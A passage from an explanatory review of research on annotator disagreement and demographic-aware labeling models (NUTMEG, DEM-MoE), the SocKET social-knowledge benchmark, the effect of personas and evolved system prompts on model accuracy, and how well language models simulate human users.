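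Suppose each of the ten annotators pays attention 80 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the two labels at random. Each gives the true label with probability 0.9, so the odds that any one label is correct are 9 to 1. MACE combines all ten labels. The seven "not offensive" labels outnumber the three "offensive" ones by four, so the odds are $9^4$, or 6,561 to 1, that the comment is not offensive. NUTMEG counts the groups separately. The odds are $9^6$ to 1 that the comment is not offensive for group A, and $9^2$, or 81 to 1, that it is offensive for group B. If the two people in group B had paid attention only 20 percent of the time, the odds for each of their labels would be just 1.5 to 1, and the odds for their group would fall to 2.25 to 1.

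Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated annotators, whose true opinions are known. They created 150 annotators, about a fifth of them in a minority group, and gave each comment five labels. As the groups disagreed more often, MACE and the other older methods recovered fewer of the minority's true labels, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. NUTMEG's estimates of each annotator's carefulness had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

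NUTMEG needs enough people from each group. In a second simulation, it identified the minority's label correctly 92 percent of the time when the minority made up 30 percent of annotators and each comment had five labels. With a minority of 10 percent, it would have needed more than 15 labels per comment to do as well. With five labels, about 59 percent of comments would get none from the minority. Recruiting more people from small groups is cheaper than adding more labels from everyone.

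The simulations also favor NUTMEG because everyone in a simulated group holds the same opinion, as NUTMEG assumes. The experiments with individual annotators showed that people in real groups don't all agree, so POPQUORN was a harder test. Ivey and colleagues trained a small language model on labels cleaned by different methods and checked how well it predicted the spread of labels from new annotators. On politeness, training on NUTMEG's labels gave better predictions than training on the majority vote, MACE's labels or the raw labels. On offensiveness, there was no significant difference. When the researchers read the comments, they found disagreements that didn't obviously match the divisions between groups, such as whether an encouraging remark containing a swear word is offensive.

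### A model with different experts for different annotators

NUTMEG cleans labels before training. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2026, with Jurgens as last author) instead builds the differences between people into the model that learns from the labels. The model, DEM-MoE, is a "mixture of experts", a network made of several smaller networks called experts. It takes in the text and learned descriptions of the annotator and their demographic traits. A gate scores the experts for each input, sends the input to the best two or three, and blends their outputs into a predicted rating. Extra terms in the training objective encourage the experts to specialize, so the model can send the same comment to different experts for annotators from different demographic groups.

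Xu and colleagues compared it with five other models on five datasets. On the largest, in which 17,172 people rated the toxicity of comments, it had the lowest average error in every demographic category. It also did best in all categories but race on POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, and in all but gender on a new set of ratings of how doctors talk to patients. On politeness, it tied with the best models for gender and education. A fine-tuned Llama model beat it on the safety of chatbot conversations, where demographics predicted little. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (Cai and Zafarani, 2026) describes similar inconsistency in hate speech detection, where demographic information helps in some settings and adds noise in others.

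These results don't overturn the finding about strangers, because DEM-MoE is also given the annotator's identity. About 92 percent of the annotators for offensiveness and 87 percent for the doctor ratings appeared in both the training and test data, so the model could have done well partly by using what it had learned about individual annotators. The toxicity result is better evidence for the demographic design, since only 40 percent of those annotators overlapped. Xu and colleagues also report that the model matched or beat three rivals on annotators it had not seen, but they averaged the ratings of each text for that test, so the result is weak evidence that the model can predict an individual's ratings.

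Ratings from small groups are scarce, so the team tried to add synthetic ones by asking language models to answer as people with given demographic profiles. They describe the match with human ratings as moderate. On three of the five datasets, the best model overall, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, had a lower average error than guessing the dataset's mean rating every time. It did worse than that guess on politeness (an error of 0.93 points against 0.85) and on the doctor ratings (1.02 against 0.87). Adding synthetic labels to the training data helped for offensiveness and safety but not for the doctor ratings, which depend heavily on patients' own experiences. For such tasks, Xu and colleagues say developers should use synthetic labels sparingly and "never as substitutes for real, diverse human judgments".

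### When a whole group is wrong

NUTMEG counts disagreement as genuine if a group shares the dissenting view and as noise if only one person holds it. It can therefore mistake an attentive annotator with an unusual opinion for a careless one, the same problem MACE had with minorities, and it can mistake an error common in a group for a perspective. POPQUORN's reading questions have right answers, yet Black annotators scored 0.09 lower than Asian annotators on the accuracy measure, a difference that Pei and Jurgens link to unequal education and opportunity. A wrong answer to a factual question shouldn't be kept just because it is common in one group.

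Pei and Jurgens checked 50 questions on which annotators' answers differed from the official ones, and found that the annotators were right and the official answer was wrong on 8 of them.

For subjective tasks, what counts as an error depends on what the developer asked annotators. In POPQUORN, people over 60 found Reddit comments more offensive than middle-aged people did, and Pei and Jurgens suggest that the older group may be less used to how people write on Reddit. An older annotator who takes a friendly obscenity for an attack is wrong about what the writer meant. But Pei and Jurgens asked annotators how offensive they themselves found each comment, and the rating correctly answers that question. A platform needs such ratings to warn writers how readers will react, but to punish malice it needs labels for what writers meant.

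Xu and colleagues suggest checking whether annotators agree with themselves and letting them discuss their labels afterwards. Showing someone the same comment twice could reveal careless labeling without penalizing a person who consistently disagrees with everyone else. It wouldn't catch someone who misunderstands a slang word the same way both times, but a discussion might, because the annotator could learn what the word means and decide whether to change the label.

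## What language models know about social life and what a persona changes

In 2023 Jurgens's group combined dozens of annotated datasets into one test of how well models recognize social qualities in a message, such as sarcasm, rudeness or boasting. The group has also studied whether giving a model a social role in its prompt makes its answers more accurate, and whether the model then behaves as a person would.

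### A test of social knowledge

In *Do LLMs Understand Social Knowledge?*, Choi, Pei and colleagues (2023) built SocKET, a benchmark of 58 tasks from 35 existing datasets. They sorted the tasks into five categories, guided by theories of how people communicate. The humor and sarcasm tasks include rating jokes and spotting irony. The offensiveness tasks range from threats to condescension, and the sentiment and emotion tasks include guessing which emoji goes with a tweet. The trustworthiness tasks cover lies, rumors, propaganda and bragging, and the social factors tasks cover politeness, empathy, intimacy and complaints. They left out any task on which BERT, a small older model, already scored above 0.95.

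*SPRIG* (Zhang, Ergen and colleagues, 2024), a later study that uses SocKET, gives a simple example of a politeness question, which asks whether the sentence "May I kindly ask for your assistance" is polite. The word "kindly" makes the answer obvious. The hobby-forum reply that a colleague can't be that bad is harder to judge because nothing in its wording is rude.

Choi and colleagues tested both small models that they trained on each task's labeled examples and general-purpose models that they gave no extra training. They counted any answer that wasn't one of the permitted labels as wrong.

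| Category | Tasks | Random guessing | GPT-3.5, no extra training | DeBERTa-V3, trained on each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humor and sarcasm | 5 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Offensiveness | 24 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Sentiment and emotion | 13 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Social factors | 6 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Trustworthiness | 10 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| All tasks | 58 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

DeBERTa-V3 did best overall, beating some models more than a hundred times larger. But it had been trained on labels from the same datasets, so it could learn each set of annotators' habits as well as anything general about jokes or insults. Most models without that training scored close to random guessing, and a small chat version of Llama 2 scored below it, at 0.29. Some of these low scores reflect failures to follow instructions, since a model that gave no permitted label got no credit even if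 it had interpreted the joke correctly.

The averages combine several kinds of score, so 0.73 doesn't mean that 73 percent of the answers were right. Offensiveness counts for more than the other categories because it has 24 of the 58 tasks. A perfect score may not be possible, since annotators disagree about many such texts and SocKET marks each answer against a single label. The scores are now mainly of historical interest because today's models are several generations ahead of GPT-3.5, the strongest general-purpose model in the test.

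To test whether language models' social skills overlap, Choi and colleagues trained a model on one task, ran it on another, and measured how closely its predictions tracked the second task's labels. They found strong overlap within the offensiveness tasks, within the emotion tasks and within the social-factors tasks, and also between politeness and offensiveness. Models trained on a general set of toxic comments even predicted abuse aimed at a particular person better than a model trained on that task. There was little overlap within the humor tasks or within the trustworthiness tasks.

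Joint training didn't help, despite the overlap. When the team trained a model on all the tasks before training it on a single one, no category improved, and average scores fell from 0.76 to 0.74 for humor and from 0.66 to 0.62 for trustworthiness. If the models had been acquiring a general social sense, training on related tasks should have helped. But many of the tasks already had thousands of labeled examples, so there may have been little left to gain.

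SocKET tests whether a model can judge a text, but not whether it would then send a suitable reply, as the bystander bots needed to do. Jurgens and 15 co-authors addressed the general problem in a 2025 white paper, *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"*, whose argument Blablablab's news page summarizes as "Benchmarks aren't enough". The co-authors include Lu Wang, who wrote the op-ed on AI testing with Jurgens.

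### Personas and factual accuracy

A persona is a role that a prompt assigns to a model, such as "You are a lawyer". Companies often put one in the system prompt, and ChatGPT's default prompt has included "You are a helpful assistant". Jurgens told The Markup (2024) that his group tested roles because people were already asking models to play them. He also said the group had found by then that a line like "a helpful assistant" can affect performance.

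Zheng, Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *Is "A Helpful Assistant" the Best Role for Large Language Models?*, reported that adding a role improved performance by at least 20 percent over a prompt containing only the question. The published version, *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2024), has two more authors and reversed that finding. It concluded that personas in system prompts do not improve performance.

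Both versions used 162 roles, including occupations such as dentist and relationships such as mother or best friend. For the first, the team tested three models with at most 11 billion parameters. For the second, it tested nine models from four open-weight families (Flan-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5), the largest with 72 billion. It also reduced the prompt templates from six to four and the questions from 2,457 to 2,410. The team doesn't explain the reversal in the main text of the published paper. Newer and larger models are an obvious possible cause, but the team changed several things at once. The lab's website still lists the published paper under its 2023 title, so readers can easily pick up the old conclusion.

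The 2,410 questions came from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, and covered 26 subjects including law, medicine and mathematics. The models answered them with each persona and, as a control, without one. For most personas, Zheng and colleagues found no significant difference from the control, and some personas lowered accuracy. Matching the role to the subject, such as a lawyer for a law question, raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points compared with a mismatched role, or about ten more correct answers if the gain applied to all the questions.

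The team then tried to pick the best persona for each question. To set an upper limit, they used the correct answers to choose whichever persona had worked, which raised accuracy significantly. They took this as evidence that for each question some persona can lead to the right answer. But a model given 162 attempts will sometimes be right by luck, since even ten random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 94 percent of the time.

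No method that chose a persona without seeing the answers came close to that limit. The team tried choosing the persona most similar to the question, identifying the question's subject and using the best persona for it, and training a classifier to predict which personas would succeed. Most of these methods barely beat picking a persona at random, and on the Qwen model they did worse.

This null result applies to questions with known answers. Zheng and colleagues didn't test a model's tone, the values it expresses or the requests it refuses, all of which a role can change without changing which option the model picks. In the experiments on annotators, naming a demographic group in the prompt did shift models' ratings of offensiveness and politeness. If the charity writer tells her assistant that it is a veteran fundraiser, her letters may well sound different, but she has no reason to trust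 the statistics in them more.

Later evidence is somewhat more favorable to expert personas. In *Principled Personas* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They argued that an expert persona should at least not lower performance and that irrelevant details should make no difference. Expert personas improved performance or had no significant effect on 78 to 100 percent of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert.

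The clearest gains came from expert personas that another model had tailored to each question, such as an expert in ancient history or, more narrowly, in Minoan civilization. With moderately specific experts, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 improved on 37 percent of tasks and got worse on none. Some of this gain may come from the hint that a tailored persona gives about the question's topic. Fixed personas, such as an "expert in biology" for every biology question, had no significant effect on average, which is consistent with Zheng and colleagues' null result.

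Irrelevant details hurt accuracy more. In the worst case, giving a model a name or a favorite color cut accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. Luz de Araujo and colleagues scored each model on its worst name or color, and chance makes the worst of 12 names look worse than it is, just as it inflates the best of 162 personas. But they also found a significant drop in a regression across models and tasks. They tried telling models to ignore such details, and having them answer without a persona first and then revise. These fixes helped the two largest models but not the smaller ones.

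### What a better system prompt can do

Other instructions in a system prompt can help even if personas add little accuracy. SPRIG, a program that Zhang and colleagues developed with Jurgens as last author, evolves a system prompt by trial and error. It starts with 9,000 short instructions in nine categories, including roles, writing styles, emotional appeals and step-by-step reasoning. In each round, SPRIG uses a small model to predict how well prompts will score and discards the weaker half. It then alters the best remaining prompts by adding, deleting, rewording, reordering or merging instructions, or by mixing two prompts together. It tests 100 of the resulting prompts on benchmarks and uses the scores to improve the small model's predictions.

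After 25 rounds, the best prompts raised average scores by about 10 percent across 42 benchmarks, on questions SPRIG had not used. Instructions about how to work, such as breaking a problem into parts first, spread quickly through the prompts. Role lines such as "you are an AI assistant" survived far less often than expected by chance. Scores rose most on math and reasoning and least on knowledge questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a prompt can help a model work through a problem more than it can help the model retrieve a fact. Scores on social tasks also rose, though an existing method that writes a separate prompt for each task did better on them.

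The same English prompts also improved results on four of five multilingual benchmarks. But the team had tuned them on three medium-sized models, and the system prompts alone gave no significant gain on larger models from the same families. Combining them with optimized task prompts improved results by 1.6 percent. A developer therefore can't assume that prompts tuned on a smaller model will help a larger one. Zhang and colleagues also note that much of their social test material came from Western annotators, and that tuning prompts to it could affect how models perform in other cultures.

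### Whether a model in a role behaves like a person

Some effects of a role do look human. In the tests by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, the largest Llama and Gemma models tended to answer more accurately when their persona had more education, on 51 to 88 percent of tasks. But a person's traits also persist from one question to the next, and models have done worse at this. In 2024 Shu, Zhang and colleagues, including Jurgens, gave models psychologists' personality questionnaires. The lab reports that models are bad at answering them consistently. Someone who agrees with "I enjoy parties" should disagree with "I avoid parties". If a model's answers contradict each other, its total score doesn't describe a stable personality.

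Assigning a role can also change traits not specified in the prompt. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens reported this effect in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025). A developer who tells an assistant to act as an economist to get better budget advice may also change its manner.

In *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked language models to play the human side of a chat. They took real conversations between people and a chatbot, usually GPT-3.5, and showed a model the person's first message and the chatbot's reply. The model had to write the person's next message or indicate that the person had left. The team tested nine models with 46 prompts on 2,000 English conversations and compared the results with the real messages on 21 measures, such as length, politeness and grammar.

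The match was weak. The models mostly kept to their own style, so they were best at imitating people who already wrote long, polite messages with few typos. They did better when the conversation was about a story than about programming. Switching models made little difference, and two larger proprietary models did no better. The wording of the prompt mattered more. Here a role line did help, as models matched people better when the prompt told them they were a human talking to a language model.

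The task is difficult partly because two people would write different things in the same conversation. Twelve of the researchers tried to write the missing messages, and they matched the originals no better than the models did on vocabulary, meaning and style. They did better on sentence structure and on knowing when to stop.

In 62 percent of the conversations, the person left after the chatbot's first reply. The models carried on 87 to 99 percent of the time. On the F1 measure, the best model scored 0.21 at predicting who would leave, compared with 0.60 for the human stand-ins and 0.55 for a coin flip. These scores exaggerate the difference in judgment, because F1 rewards predicting endings often when most conversations end. A program that ended every conversation would have scored about 0.77. But Ivey and colleagues also found that the models stopped about equally often whether or not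 the real person had left. This is a problem for developers who test assistants on simulated users, because those users may keep going after a bad answer that would make a real person leave.

Other groups found similar limits in 2026. Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, gave personalities to three closed-source models and had them take part in disputes. The models diverged significantly from people with matching traits in matching disputes. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) reports that models given only a prompt played math students poorly, and that further training made them much better but still limited. Results like these are hard to compare because each group uses its own tasks and measures, so Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026) offer a standard benchmark in *SIMBENCH*.

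*Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behaviors?*, a 2024 study by Xie, Chen and colleagues, including Jurgens, was more favorable. According to the lab's summary, models do place trust in others as people do. Deciding whether to trust someone is a much narrower behavior than holding a conversation, so a model could do it well and still converse badly.
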